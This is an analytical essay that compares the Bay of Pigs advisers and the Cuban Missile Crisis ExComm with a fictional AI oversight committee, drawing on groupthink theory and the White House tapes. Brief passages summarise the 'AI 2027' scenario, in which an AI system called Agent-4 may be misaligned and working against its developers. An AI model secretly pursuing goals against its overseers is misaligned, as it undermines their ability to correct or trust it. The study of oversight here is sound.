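# Small Crisis Committees and Catastrophic Risk: Groupthink, the Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm and AI Scenario Committees

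## What a crisis committee is and why these cases are compared

A crisis committee is a small group that makes or advises on an urgent decision with very high stakes. Governments form such committees when a threat arrives faster than their ordinary offices can deal with it. Usually, one of the options might cause a catastrophe, but waiting is also risky because the threat may grow or a rival may pull ahead. The members have little time, and they must decide without the information they most want, such as what the adversary intends or whether a warning sign is real.

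Two of the most studied crisis committees advised John F. Kennedy on Cuba. In early 1961, a group of senior officials considered with him whether to land a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Eighteen months later, many of the same people served on ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The landing was a fiasco, while the missile crisis ended without a war, so it is tempting to compare the two to learn what a good group does differently. A third, fictional committee appears in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence, in which company and government officials must decide whether to keep using an AI system that may be working against them. No real committee has left a long record of such decisions, so the older cases are the obvious place to look for how such a group might behave.

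### The three cases

The Bay of Pigs plan was already under way when Kennedy took office. The CIA's exile brigade trained from November 1960 to March 1961, according to the National Archives' *The Ex-Men Did It* (2021). A chronology in the Amark Foundation's archive dates Kennedy's first briefing as President to 28 January 1961. On 11 March Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, presented him with four alternative courses of action. Bissell also made the CIA's main presentation when Kennedy met his advisers again on 6 April, according to the State Department's *84. Editorial Note*. The plan depended on Cubans joining the invaders, according to the JFK Library's *The Bay of Pigs*. On 15 April eight bombers attacked Cuban airfields but left most of Castro's air force intact, and Kennedy cancelled a second strike. About 1,400 exiles began landing on 17 April. Castro's forces defeated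 them in three days, as Keesing's Record of World Events' *Abortive Invasion Attempt by Anti-Castro Exiles* (1961) reported that June. *Assault Brigade 2506 and the Bay of Pigs* gives the toll as 114 dead and 1,189 imprisoned.

The missile crisis ran from 16 to 28 October 1962. An American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and Kennedy called his advisers together on the morning of the 16th. Over the following days they argued about air strikes, an invasion and a naval blockade. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. He formally created ExComm the same day in *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (Kennedy, 1962), with himself as chairman, twelve other regular members and a meeting every morning at ten. The committee first met officially on 23 October, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade, but historians use the name for the earlier meetings too. On 28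 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. The United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

*AI 2027* sets its fictional case in October 2027. An American company, OpenBrain, relies on an AI system called Agent-4 to do most of its research. There is some evidence, but no proof, that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. After someone leaks an internal memo about this to the press, the White House creates the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and government officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. The story then splits into a slowdown ending and a racing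 ending. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

In both of Kennedy's cases, the 1961 decision and the air strike considered in 1962, the dangerous option was to do something new. For the fictional Oversight Committee, the dangerous option is to carry on as before, and interrupting it takes a majority. Anyone who reads Kennedy's cases as lessons in restraint therefore has to ask what restraint means when the risk comes from leaving things as they are.

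### How far each case was a crisis

Writers on international politics have long used the word "crisis" loosely, as the political scientist Charles Hermann complained more than half a century ago. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, Hermann (1969) defined a crisis as a situation that threatens goals the decision-makers rank highly, leaves them little time before it changes, and takes them by surprise. He treated threat, time and surprise as scales along the three axes of a cube, so every situation has a place inside the cube. A full crisis sits in the corner where threat is high, time is short and nobody expected it.

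Whether a situation is a crisis depends on how it looks to the people deciding. Kennedy's advisers had about a week before the blockade, much longer than the few minutes an incoming missile would allow. Hermann still places the missile crisis near the short end of the range of decision times, because the advisers believed that once the missiles were operational, they could hardly remove them without some being fired in retaliation.

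The Bay of Pigs is not among Hermann's examples, and it fits his idea of a crisis badly. Eleven weeks passed between Kennedy's first briefing and the landing, and Washington chose the date. On Hermann's cube this looks closer to what he called a deliberative situation, with high threat, extended time and plenty of warning. The Oversight Committee's situation is more like the missile crisis, because the rival is close and the researchers say that years of progress are happening in weeks. It is harder to judge whether the situation comes as a surprise. Hermann took contingency plans as a sign that a situation was at least partly expected, and in the scenario officials were asking two months earlier what to do if an AI system goes rogue. They have agreed on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres, though nobody is sure what a plan to prevent the problem would look like.

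A definition that requires only urgency and very high stakes covers all three cases, but it groups slow planning with responses to sudden alarm. If Kennedy's advisers went wrong in 1961 for reasons peculiar to a long secret project, the lesson may not apply to people with a few days to act. Hermann saw a related problem in the study of crises generally. Scholars wrote detailed histories of single crises without asking the same questions of each, so readers could not easily draw a general rule from them.

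### Advising and deciding

ExComm and the Oversight Committee also differ in what their members have the power to do. In *Resolve, Accept, or Avoid*, Hermann, Stein and colleagues (2001) identify the decider by who can commit the government's resources. A leader who alone can commit them, and has not even tacitly handed the choice to advisers, is the decider, however many people are in the room. The group is the decider if its members reach a binding decision together.

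By this test, Kennedy decided in both of his cases. His memorandum of 22 October made him chairman and set no voting rule. A president in that position can overrule a majority, so a lone dissenter needs to persuade only the president. The weakness is that the president's leanings matter a great deal, and advisers who guess them early may adjust their advice to match.

The Oversight Committee, by contrast, decides by vote. At 6–4, one member of the majority changing sides produces a tie and two reverse the result, so the rule for ties and the choice of members can matter as much as the arguments. Hermann and colleagues also describe coalitions, whose members meet together but are bound to positions taken elsewhere, such as party representatives in a cabinet. A committee made up half of company executives and half of officials could easily become one. If the officials were voting on instructions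 from the White House, studying the committee's discussion would not explain much.

Hermann and colleagues allow that when a group sits with a leader throughout the deliberations, the decision may reflect a collective effort. So evidence about group discussion can be relevant to ExComm even though nobody there held a binding vote, while evidence about voting rules is much less relevant.

### Three ways a group can go wrong

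Groupthink is the best known of these. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term for cases where a close-knit group's desire for agreement keeps it from critically appraising its options. Members keep their doubts to themselves, or talk themselves out of them, because they value the group and its harmony. Hermann and colleagues describe the typical result as premature closure, in which an authoritative member proposes an option early and the others accept it without seriously testing it or comparing it with alternatives. Janis's theory of the causes centres on the group's closeness, and he based much of it on the Bay of Pigs.

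Group polarization is the tendency of discussion to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned. It can happen even when nobody suppresses doubts. Suppose five advisers privately rate their support for an air strike from 0 to 10, and their average before the meeting is 6.8. Everyone speaks openly, and afterwards the private average is 8. A group that began at 3 would tend to end up lower. The idea is simplest to apply when the options lie along a scale like this one. Hermann and colleagues use the missile crisis as an example of options without any obvious common scale, which makes polarization harder to identify there.

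A hidden profile is a group decision task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone. The term comes from laboratory studies of groups. Suppose there are four good reasons for plan A and six for plan B, all of equal weight. Each of three members knows all four reasons for A but only two of the reasons for B, a different two for each member. Every member therefore sees more reasons for A and sincerely prefers it. They would choose B if they shared everything they knew, but if they discuss only the facts they all know, they will quickly agree on A, the worse plan.

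These failures can produce identical minutes, recording a short meeting and a unanimous decision. Secret ballots before and after the discussion would help to tell them apart. Under groupthink in its plainest form, members would record doubts on the ballots that nobody voiced in the meeting. Polarization would appear as a shift between the two ballots. With a hidden profile, members might vote honestly and consistently for the wrong option, and only an inventory of what each member knew at the start would expose the problem. Hermann and colleagues distinguish how a group handles information from how it handles options, while noting that real groups do both at once. A hidden profile is a failure of information, whereas groupthink, as they use the term, is mostly a failure in handling options.

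Members of a committee can all speak up and share everything they know, and still be wrong because they all trust the same bad source. These shared mistakes are called correlated errors, and adding members who read the same briefing does not fix them. A committee runs this risk when it hears about a plan mainly from the agency that designed it, or learns about a suspect AI system largely through reports written by another AI system.

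### Process quality and outcome

Process quality is how well a group searched for options, weighed risks and used information, regardless of how things turned out. The outcome also depends on other things, such as luck and the adversary's choices. A committee can therefore decide badly and still get a good outcome, just as a driver can speed through red lights and arrive safely.

The distinction matters more as the disaster in question becomes rarer. Suppose a reckless driver crashes on one trip in a hundred and a careful one on one trip in ten thousand, and a passenger starts out thinking the driver is equally likely to be either kind. A safe arrival is almost no evidence of which kind the driver is, and should lower the passenger's probability of recklessness only from 50 per cent to about 49.8 per cent. A crash is strong evidence and should raise it to about 99 per cent.

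The missile crisis ended without nuclear war, but that alone tells us very little about how well ExComm worked. The failure at the Bay of Pigs may tell us more, depending on how often careful groups fail. In the driving example, a crash is strong evidence of carelessness only because careful drivers rarely crash. If careful groups fail fairly often, a failure is weaker evidence of a bad process. The people who judge the process also usually know the outcome, and they may search harder for flaws in a group that failed. They should therefore score a committee's process on what its members could have known at the time.

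### What each kind of evidence can show

Documents show who met, what papers they saw and what someone thought worth writing down, but they can be weaker evidence than they appear. The State Department's account of the meeting of 6 April 1961, for example, draws on notes that a general prepared on 9 May, after the landing had failed, and on an appointment book that leaves out Bissell. The secret recordings of ExComm preserve people's exact words and how they responded to each other, though they miss private doubts and conversations held elsewhere.

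Studies that score many crises can test whether a pattern holds beyond one famous case. *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking* (Beasley, Kaarbo and colleagues, 2001) applied one framework to 65 cases to test this. Such studies have trouble separating causes from correlations. Laboratory experiments are much better at identifying causes because the experimenter can change one feature of a group and hold the rest constant, but the participants are not risking a war. Researchers can use formal models to work out what must follow if members form opinions and vote in a stated way, but not whether real members do so.

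The evidence on AI is more recent. A scenario records what its writers find plausible, and *AI 2027* says that its writers are not particularly attached to their story and invites others to write different branches. Role-playing exercises let observers watch people argue under some pressure, but the participants all know that the game will end. When an AI company pauses a system, the consequences are real, but outsiders learn about the reasoning mostly from what the company decides to publish.

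## Groupthink theory and the Bay of Pigs decision

The best-known explanation of why Kennedy's advisers let the Bay of Pigs landing go ahead is groupthink. After the defeat, Kennedy asked how he and his advisers could have been so stupid, and Janis took up that question in his article *Groupthink* (1971). Janis rejected stupidity as the answer because the group included some of the ablest people in American government, and he looked instead at how they behaved together. He expanded the article into a book in 1972 and revised the book in 1982.

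Most of the secret record was still closed when Janis devised the theory. The government released parts of its main inquiry in 1977, a historian published private notes by Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, in 1984, and the CIA's internal investigation came out in the late 1990s. Researchers can use these documents to check the theory against its most famous example.

### How groupthink is supposed to work

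Janis's theory starts with a cohesive group, whose members like each other and value belonging. Cohesion alone does not cause groupthink, and in the book Janis lists further conditions that make it likely: the group has little contact with outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred option, it does not routinely work through options methodically, its members have similar backgrounds, and it faces a stressful threat. Under these conditions, the members' wish to agree can replace their judgement of the options.

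In Janis's account, members of a close group hold back because they are reluctant to spoil its unity, not because they fear the leader. This reluctance inclines each of them to believe that whatever the leader or the majority favours must be sound. Janis cites studies in which people who felt accepted by a group showed less overt conformity, which suggests that they were less afraid of punishment for speaking out. He thought members seek unity for comfort, since people who share responsibility for a grave decision help each other to stay calm and keep their self-respect.

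Janis's article lists six resulting defects in the group's work. The group considers only a few options, often two. It does not reconsider its preferred option when new risks emerge, or its rejected options to see whether their drawbacks could be reduced. It makes little effort to consult experts, pays attention mainly to facts that support its preference, and prepares no plan for foreseeable setbacks. The book adds a seventh defect, a failure to think through the group's objectives. A group with these defects will usually choose badly, though it may get a good result by luck.

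The Bay of Pigs decision, then, counts as groupthink only if the advisers were a close group and their wish to stay one kept them from examining the plan. A bad plan and a quiet meeting are not enough.

### The eight symptoms

Janis also lists eight symptoms of groupthink and illustrates most of them with the Bay of Pigs. Two concern the group's inflated view of itself. The first is an illusion of invulnerability, which makes members over-optimistic and leads them to ignore warnings. On Janis's account, Kennedy's advisers still believed they could hide America's part in the landing even after news of the plan had leaked. The second is an unquestioned belief in their own morality, which leads members to pass over ethical objections. The evidence for this symptom is mostly that advisers did not raise such objections in meetings. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, put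 his in a memorandum instead.

Members of such a group also close their minds to what is outside it. They rationalise by explaining away warnings together, though Janis's examples of this come from Vietnam and Pearl Harbor rather than Cuba. They also stereotype the enemy as too evil to negotiate with or too weak and stupid to matter. Kennedy's advisers believed that obsolete B-26 bombers could destroy Castro's air force in one surprise attack, that a small brigade could hold a beachhead against his army, and that he was not clever enough to put down an uprising. Janis concedes that faulty intelligence explains much of this, but he criticises the advisers because none of them questioned the CIA planners about it.

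The other four symptoms involve pressure to agree. First, members put direct pressure on anyone who expresses doubt. Janis's example is odd, because he thinks Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone else. But Kennedy let the CIA's representatives refute each doubt immediately, when he could have asked whether others shared it. Second, members censor themselves. Schlesinger did this and later reproached himself bitterly. Third, everyone takes the silence for agreement, which creates an illusion of unanimity. In fact, Kennedy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Secretary of Defence Robert McNamara had widely differing assumptions about the plan. Fourth, some members act as what Janis calls mindguards, who protect the leader from unwelcome information. Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, told Schlesinger that the President had made up his mind and that Schlesinger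 should not press his doubts further. Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group who had heard about the plan.

Janis takes some of his most vivid examples from one witness, Schlesinger, in his 1965 memoir. Bates and Rosenbloom (1998), in *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Harvard teaching case, call the memoir invaluable on the atmosphere in the White House but advise readers to be skeptical of it as history. They also date Robert Kennedy's warning to 11 April, a week after the most important meeting. By then Schlesinger had begun to reconcile himself to the landing, so the warning probably changed little.

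### The plan that Kennedy inherited

The CIA's first plan, in January 1960, was to train fewer than thirty exiles who would join the underground in Cuba. By November, Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, had concluded that there was no organised underground for them to join. He ordered the trainers to prepare all but 60 of more than 400 recruits for a conventional landing. He thought this a minor, internal change and did not consult President Eisenhower at the time. According to Bates and Rosenbloom's chronology, Kennedy, then president-elect, heard about the new concept on 29 November, two days before Eisenhower did.

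An important condition for the invasion was lost during the handover. Vandenbroucke's *The "Confessions" of Allen Dulles* (1984) quotes a State Department memorandum written two days before Kennedy took office. According to the memorandum, the Defense Department, the CIA and the State Department's bureau for Latin America had all judged that the plan might fail to overthrow Castro. They had therefore assumed that the government would not launch it unless it was prepared to do whatever else was needed, openly or secretly, to guarantee success. Kennedy ruled out any American combat role from the start, but the planning continued.

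### What "a fair chance" meant

In late January Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to review the CIA's plan, which then had the brigade landing near Trinidad, a town on Cuba's south coast. On 3 February, after a long list of reservations, the Joint Chiefs concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". They warned that the staff and plans for supplying the troops were marginal at best and would prove inadequate against moderate, determined resistance. The landing force had no amphibious training. The Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless there was a sizeable uprising or the brigade received substantial reinforcements. The Joint Chiefs also listed the degree of popular support as unknown, so it is hard to see how they could have calculated the chance of success.

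Brigadier General David Gray, whose committee had studied the plan for the Chiefs, later explained that they expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". Bates and Rosenbloom take this remark from a 1979 book by Peter Wyden. Retellings often add a figure, usually 30 per cent, but it appears in neither the Chiefs' published evaluation nor Bates and Rosenbloom's account.

It is clearer that Gray's committee gave the Joint Chiefs a rather gloomy assessment and that the Chiefs toned it down before it reached the White House. The Chiefs were still following Eisenhower's rules, under which their job was to brief, and volunteering opinions on another agency's operation would have been impertinent. Kennedy's people did not know about this convention and took the lack of criticism as an endorsement.

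Several other estimates were in circulation, and they did not all refer to the same thing.

| Who estimated, and when | Estimate | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA planners, 30 January | "very high" | Staying in the landing area at first | Amark Foundation |
| Joint Chiefs, 3 February | "a fair chance" | Ultimate success at Trinidad | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Officers who inspected the training camp, late February | 85 to 15 against | Taking Castro by surprise | Bates and Rosenbloom |
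| Bissell, in a paper urging the landing | "a good chance" | Overthrowing Castro, or at least starting a damaging civil war | Amark Foundation |
| Bissell to Robert Kennedy, the week before the landing | About two in three | Success | Bates and Rosenbloom |

The inspectors put the chance of surprise at 15 per cent and reported that the landing would fail without it, since a single plane with heavy machine guns could sink most of the ships. By their judgement, then, the plan had at most a 15 per cent chance of success. The Chiefs nevertheless told Kennedy that it could be expected to achieve initial success, and Bissell's estimate of two in three was more than four times the inspectors' maximum. Phrases such as "a fair chance" and "a good chance" sound similar enough to hide a gap like this. If both parties had written down a number for the same event, such as the fall of Castro without American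 troops, someone would probably have noticed it.

A number alone would not have been enough. Bissell gave Robert Kennedy one, but also assured him that failure was almost impossible because the men could always become guerrillas, which by then was no longer true.

### The landing site and the mountains

At Trinidad the brigade would have landed near the Escambray Mountains, where anti-Castro guerrillas were already operating. The Chiefs relied on this in their February evaluation, reasoning that if the beachhead fell, the men would withdraw into the mountains, so the mission would not fail completely and the United States would not necessarily have to intervene to save its prestige.

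On 11 March Kennedy called the Trinidad plan too spectacular and told the CIA to find a quieter place. Within days the planners proposed three sites and recommended the Bay of Pigs. The Chiefs agreed that it was the best of the three but still preferred Trinidad, a preference the senior civilians seem to have overlooked. Eighty miles of often impassable swamp lay between the new site and the mountains, so the change Kennedy had ordered made failure more damaging. Yet on 8 April he told Schlesinger that the men could "melt into the mountains" if things went wrong, and that a failure would therefore do little harm.

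The change also undercut the hope of an uprising. Cubans had to know about the landing in order to revolt, but Kennedy wanted it kept quiet. A planning paper of 16 March, *Anti-Castro Resistance in Cuba* (1961), estimated that a quarter of the population would actively support the invaders and at most a fifth would oppose them, but only if the force was well armed and had already secured a foothold. When Kennedy pressed Bissell on the point on 29 March, Bissell insisted that the brigade could count on a quarter of the population. After the defeat, Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, spent almost six months interviewing officials and reading the files. According to the National Security Archive (2026), he concluded that the agency had no intelligence evidence that Cubans in significant numbers could or would join the invaders.

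### The meeting of 4 April 1961

By early April, stopping the operation had become awkward. Guatemala's president wanted the brigade out of his country by the end of the month, the rainy season was about to interrupt its training, and Castro would soon have Soviet jets. Dulles warned Kennedy of a "disposal problem", since disappointed exiles would wander round the United States telling people what they had been doing. The military was already making detailed arrangements. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, Lemnitzer (1961) informed the Atlantic commander on 1 April that the Chiefs had approved another destroyer to escort the invasion convoy.

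On 30 March Senator J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, who had followed the plan in the newspapers, gave Kennedy a long memorandum against it. He argued that the landing was illegal and immoral, that the US role would become known, and that the United States might have to choose between letting the exiles fail and sending more and more help. A day later Bowles (1961), in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State*, told Rusk that he found the proposal "profoundly disturbing". When Bowles kept pressing him, Rusk answered that it wasn't going to amount to anything.

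Kennedy invited Fulbright to put his case to the advisers on the evening of 4 April. Accounts differ on what happened next. Janis writes that Kennedy moved to another item without asking for reactions. Bates and Rosenbloom write that he polled the advisers for a yes or no on the whole plan, and that nobody voted no, not even several men who later claimed serious doubts. Gray's notes of the meeting record that Rusk "expressed opposition to the plan", while McNamara and two other officials approved. Gray wrote the notes after the defeat, so they are an imperfect check on the other accounts. But if he was right, the Secretary of State objected and the group went ahead anyway, which is a different failure from silence and weakens Janis's picture of Rusk as a mindguard.

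Other parts of the notes support Janis. Kennedy again said he preferred to infiltrate the men in groups of 200 to 250 and build up from there. Colonel Jack Hawkins, the CIA's paramilitary chief, replied that small groups would only alert Castro, who would eliminate them one by one. Gray records no discussion of the idea after that.

Kennedy did not call on Schlesinger, but took him aside afterwards and asked what he thought. Schlesinger felt he had answered badly and wrote out his view early the next morning. His memorandum is milder than its reputation. He opposed the landing "on balance", thought going ahead only slightly riskier than abandoning the plan, and would have supported a swift, surgical stroke. He predicted that the world would hold the United States responsible and that a long struggle would create pressure to send in the Marines. He also called the evidence for an uprising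 inconclusive, so Janis overstates his case when he writes that no adviser questioned the planners' assumptions.

Schlesinger, the group's most persistent internal critic, did not mention the lost mountain refuge or the brigade's dependence on control of the air. These two facts most damaged the plan, and he apparently did not know them. If he had spoken up on 4 April, the others would have heard an argument about America's reputation, which they could weigh against the CIA's assurance of victory. Kennedy did not discuss Schlesinger's objections, and told him that he had reserved the right to stop the landing up to 24 hours beforehand.

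On 13 April Kennedy received a report from Hawkins that praised the brigade and shared its officers' confidence. Robert Kennedy later said this report did the most to persuade his brother to go ahead. Hawkins had helped to plan the operation, so his reassurance was not independent.

### Other explanations

Vandenbroucke's evidence suggests that much of the failure happened before the advisers met. In 1965 Dulles, angry at memoirs that blamed the disaster on Kennedy's intelligence and military advisers, drafted a reply but decided not to publish it. In his handwritten notes he admits that he and his colleagues never objected when Kennedy insisted that the landing start a revolt while remaining quiet, deniable and without American combat troops. They feared that an argument might harden Kennedy against the action they wanted, and they expected him to authorise whatever the landing needed once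 it was in trouble. Eisenhower had done so in 1954, when he sent aircraft to rescue a faltering CIA coup in Guatemala.

Dulles gained nothing by admitting this, which makes it more believable, but he was writing four years later to defend his reputation, and a plan that counted on rescue looks less foolish than one that could not work. He maintained that the planners had made clear how much the new site would hurt the brigade's chances of escaping as guerrillas. Bissell conceded in 1984 that nobody made this clear to the President, and the official inquiry under General Maxwell Taylor supports Bissell. Dulles sat on that inquiry's board, which is a reason to be careful with its account of the CIA's motives.

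If the planners were filtering what the President heard, franker discussion among his advisers would have helped less than Janis supposed, because the advisers would have been working from the same filtered information. But the CIA did not hide the swamps, and as Vandenbroucke remarks, a glance at a map would have shown that they ruled out the guerrilla option. The mistake therefore required both that someone deceive, or at least leave a misunderstanding uncorrected, and that someone else fail to check.

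Investigators of the defeat mostly argued about whether the CIA or the White House was to blame. Kirkpatrick blamed the agency and wrote that its officials should have told the President to halt the operation. Bissell's directorate wrote a formal rejoinder, which a later study published by the CIA discusses alongside Kirkpatrick's survey. Hawkins devoted a section of his May 1961 record to the policy restrictions on the operation, and he thought that cancelling air strikes had doomed it. The CIA released a new copy of this record in November 2024. The Federation of American Scientists reported the release of another CIA history, a 1984 draft that the agency had long withheld. The CIA attached a warning about the draft's "serious shortcomings in scholarship" and polemical tone. These accounts are useful for understanding what the planners knew, but much less so for understanding how the advisers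 influenced each other.

Later evidence has strengthened another explanation, that Kennedy judged his options mainly by how much they would hurt him politically. Cancelling would have left him with angry exiles and a reputation for weakness, and Dulles asked him whether he was going to be any less anti-Communist than Eisenhower. An open invasion would have damaged him abroad. So he kept the operation but made it smaller and quieter, which the people who had to carry it out disliked. This explains the choice of site and the cancelled air strike well, but not why a president so alert to political damage accepted a high risk of public defeat. He must also have believed, wrongly, that the brigade could disappear from the landing site into the mountains, so the political explanation depends on that error.

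The advisers may also have been too new to each other. The political scientist Eric Stern uses the term "new group syndrome" for the caution and deference that come from being unsure of one's role and standing in a recently formed group. On 4 April the administration was 74 days old. Schlesinger, whose job was vaguely defined, thought that pressing his objections would only get him a reputation as a nuisance. Rusk may have worried about looking soft compared with the CIA. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was dismantling Eisenhower's system of committees, while the Chiefs were still following that system's etiquette.

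This explanation fits the documents better than groupthink does in one respect, since people who had worked together for eleven weeks are not an obvious example of a close-knit group. However, attachment can form quickly in a team that has just won an election, and Schlesinger remembered the mood as euphoric. The theories also differ in that groupthink should grow worse as a group becomes closer, whereas a new group's troubles should fade as its members learn where they stand. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) offers another group explanation. It compares Kennedy's advisers with President Nixon's and attributes both disasters to a "runaway norm", a shared standard of conduct that escalates. That could happen without anybody suppressing a doubt to preserve harmony.

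Groupthink is still a good description of some of what went wrong. The advisers left the planners' assumptions largely unexamined, and some kept quiet. But Janis's proposed cause, a wish to protect the group's warmth and unity, is the least documented part of his account. The recorded reasons for holding back are mostly low status, fear of seeming soft and deference to experts, which could also arise in a group whose members felt little attachment to it.

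### What Kennedy changed afterwards

Janis claims that Kennedy then changed how his advisers worked, and that the changes kept nearly the same people from repeating their mistakes in the missile crisis. He based several of his remedies on that later group. The leader should not state a preference at the start. Members should split into subgroups under different chairmen, invite outside experts to challenge them, and appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the majority. After reaching a preliminary agreement, they should hold a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts. But the article does not cite any order or memorandum in which Kennedy adopted such procedures because of the Bay of Pigs.

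The documents link the defeat most firmly to changes at the CIA. Kennedy asked Schlesinger to find out what he could learn from how the British organised their intelligence services. Schlesinger reported on 18 May 1961 that the interesting feature was how the British kept their secret service "under continuous policy control". In a longer memorandum he proposed putting the CIA under the State Department and separating its intelligence gathering from its operations. Kennedy did not break up the agency, but he eased out Dulles, who resigned that November, and Bissell.

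These steps match Kennedy's own diagnosis. He told Schlesinger that he would overrule someone on the minimum wage without hesitation, but that one always assumes the military and intelligence people have some secret that ordinary mortals lack. He was describing deference to specialists, which a president can correct by getting information from people who did not write the plan, whether or not his advisers get along. By October 1962 he had a new CIA director, had distrusted the military and intelligence specialists for a year and a half, and had advisers who had worked together for twenty-one months. These changes could explain any improvement in how they deliberated as easily as new rules for meetings could.

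## How ExComm reached its decisions, from the recordings

Kennedy had a secret taping system installed in the White House in the summer of 1962, according to Coleman's *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*, and it recorded many of ExComm's discussions that October. Janis had no access to the tapes when he presented ExComm as an example of a group that avoided groupthink, so they are a good test of his account.

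### What the tapes hold and what they miss

Welch and Blight (1987), in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, note that only Kennedy, and possibly his brother Robert, knew about the recording. The other advisers could not have been performing for historians, but Kennedy could have been, so his own remarks call for some caution.

The recordings came out slowly. Transcripts of the first day's meetings appeared in 1985. That summer McGeorge Bundy got permission to hear the still-classified tapes because he had been in the room, and he transcribed the meetings of 27 October himself. *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) is a shortened version of his transcript, published after officials had removed some secret passages. By 1997 the tapes themselves were public.

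Listeners have disagreed about what is on the recordings. Bundy claimed no expert skill as a transcriber, but reported hearing "no voice raised in anger". Sheldon Stern, who was historian at the JFK Library and the first person outside ExComm to hear the tapes, describes Kennedy snapping and barking at his advisers in the same meetings. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*, Stern calls Bundy's transcripts incomplete. At one point Bundy objects to discussing a trade when Khrushchev had offered better terms the day before. In the version Bundy and Blight published, Kennedy replies that they have to assume the newer, public offer is the Soviet position. In Stern's version he first interrupts with "Well he's now offered us a new one!" Blight may have cut the line to save space, but the President sounds much calmer without it. Ernest May and Philip Zelikow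 published a much fuller set of transcripts in 1997. Stern disputed many of their readings, and a revised edition followed in 2001. The sociologist David Gibson has since analysed the conversations, chiefly for how the group dealt with the danger of war.

A bigger problem is that the tapes have the largest gaps for the days when opinion moved from an air strike to a blockade. No tape exists of the sessions that the advisers held without Kennedy on 17 and 19 October. For the meeting of 20 October, when he settled on the blockade, there are only minutes, though detailed ones. There is no record of his private talks with his brother and with Theodore Sorensen, his counsel and speechwriter.

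### Janis's model committee

Janis based several of his remedies for groupthink, such as subgroups and outside experts, on his understanding of ExComm. He also describes Kennedy staying away from some sessions to avoid swaying the others, and advisers questioning each other on matters outside their own departments. His sources were memoirs and early histories, several by people with an interest in the President's reputation.

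Kennedy consulted Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state; Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defence; and Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow. On 19 October the advisers divided into two groups, one for the blockade and one for the air strike. Kim and Martín (2021) explain in *At the Brink of Nuclear War* that Kennedy was absent on 17 October because he kept his normal appointments, including a campaign trip to Connecticut, so that Moscow would not suspect anything. But he also chose to stay out of the discussion when he got back that night.

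Acheson, who had argued for an air strike, thought the meetings "repetitive, leaderless, and a waste of time" and eventually withdrew. Elizabeth Cohn, in a chapter of Nathan's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* (1992), thinks historians have been wrong to attribute his criticism to bitterness over losing that argument.

### From an air strike to a blockade

At the first meeting, late on the morning of 16 October, the advisers knew of one launch site for medium-range missiles and did not know whether the warheads had arrived. Kennedy listened more than he argued, but he made clear what he expected to do: "We're going to take out these missiles." By the evening the CIA thought there were 16 to 24 missiles, not yet ready and very easy to damage. Nearly everyone now favoured bombing, and they mainly disagreed about how much to bomb. McNamara reported that the Joint Chiefs all wanted to hit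 aircraft, airfields and possible warhead stores as well, which would take around 700 sorties a day. Kennedy insisted on keeping the option of striking only the missiles, because he thought it would be easier to justify to the world.

The blockade was a minor item when it first came up. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, mentioned it in the morning as something to do after bombing. In the evening McNamara listed it as a separate option, and Cohn credits him with introducing it in that form.

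Kim and Martín traced five people through four meetings, using transcripts for the first three and the minutes for the last.

| | 16 October, morning | 16 October, evening | 18 October | 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | At least a strike on the missiles | Keep the small strike open; inform allies | Announce the discovery, then hit only the missiles; perhaps a trade | Blockade |
| McNamara | Broad strike, but only before the missiles are ready | Broad surprise strike | Broad strike; a day's warning would do no harm | Blockade |
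| Rusk | Prefers pressure without violence | Small strike, with messages to Khrushchev and Castro | Large attack with a legal basis | Blockade |
| Bundy | Open to a small strike; wants a political plan too | Small surprise strike | Sides with Kennedy; a strike could go with a trade | Air strike |
| Taylor | Broad surprise strike | Broad surprise strike | Broad surprise strike | Air strike |

By 18 October the CIA had also found sites for longer-range missiles that could reach most of the American population. This made the advisers more eager to act, but objections to a surprise attack were growing. George Ball, Rusk's under secretary, compared it with Pearl Harbor. Llewellyn Thompson, a recent ambassador to Moscow, warned that it would kill many Russians. That evening, according to an account that Cohn cites, eleven advisers favoured a blockade and six an air strike, but the agreement broke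 down when Kennedy started asking questions. He told them he had tentatively chosen the blockade and sent them away to think again.

On the morning of 19 October Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs, who pressed him for an air strike or an invasion. He reminded them that an attack on Cuba could lead to nuclear strikes on American cities and 80 to 100 million casualties. He came out frustrated and, as Sorensen remembered it, told his brother and Sorensen to "pull the group together quickly". But the advisers kept arguing, and Sorensen complained that they were not serving the President well.

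On 20 October the CIA reported that about eight missiles were ready to fire. McNamara now backed the blockade, along with Rusk, Sorensen and Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations. Bundy instead favoured a quick air strike, which he thought would present the Soviets with an accomplished fact. Taylor, the CIA's director John McCone and Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon agreed with Bundy. Kennedy chose the blockade, then heard the case for an air strike one last time the next morning. Coleman says one reason against the strike was that commanders could not guarantee they would destroy every missile site before the Soviets fired.

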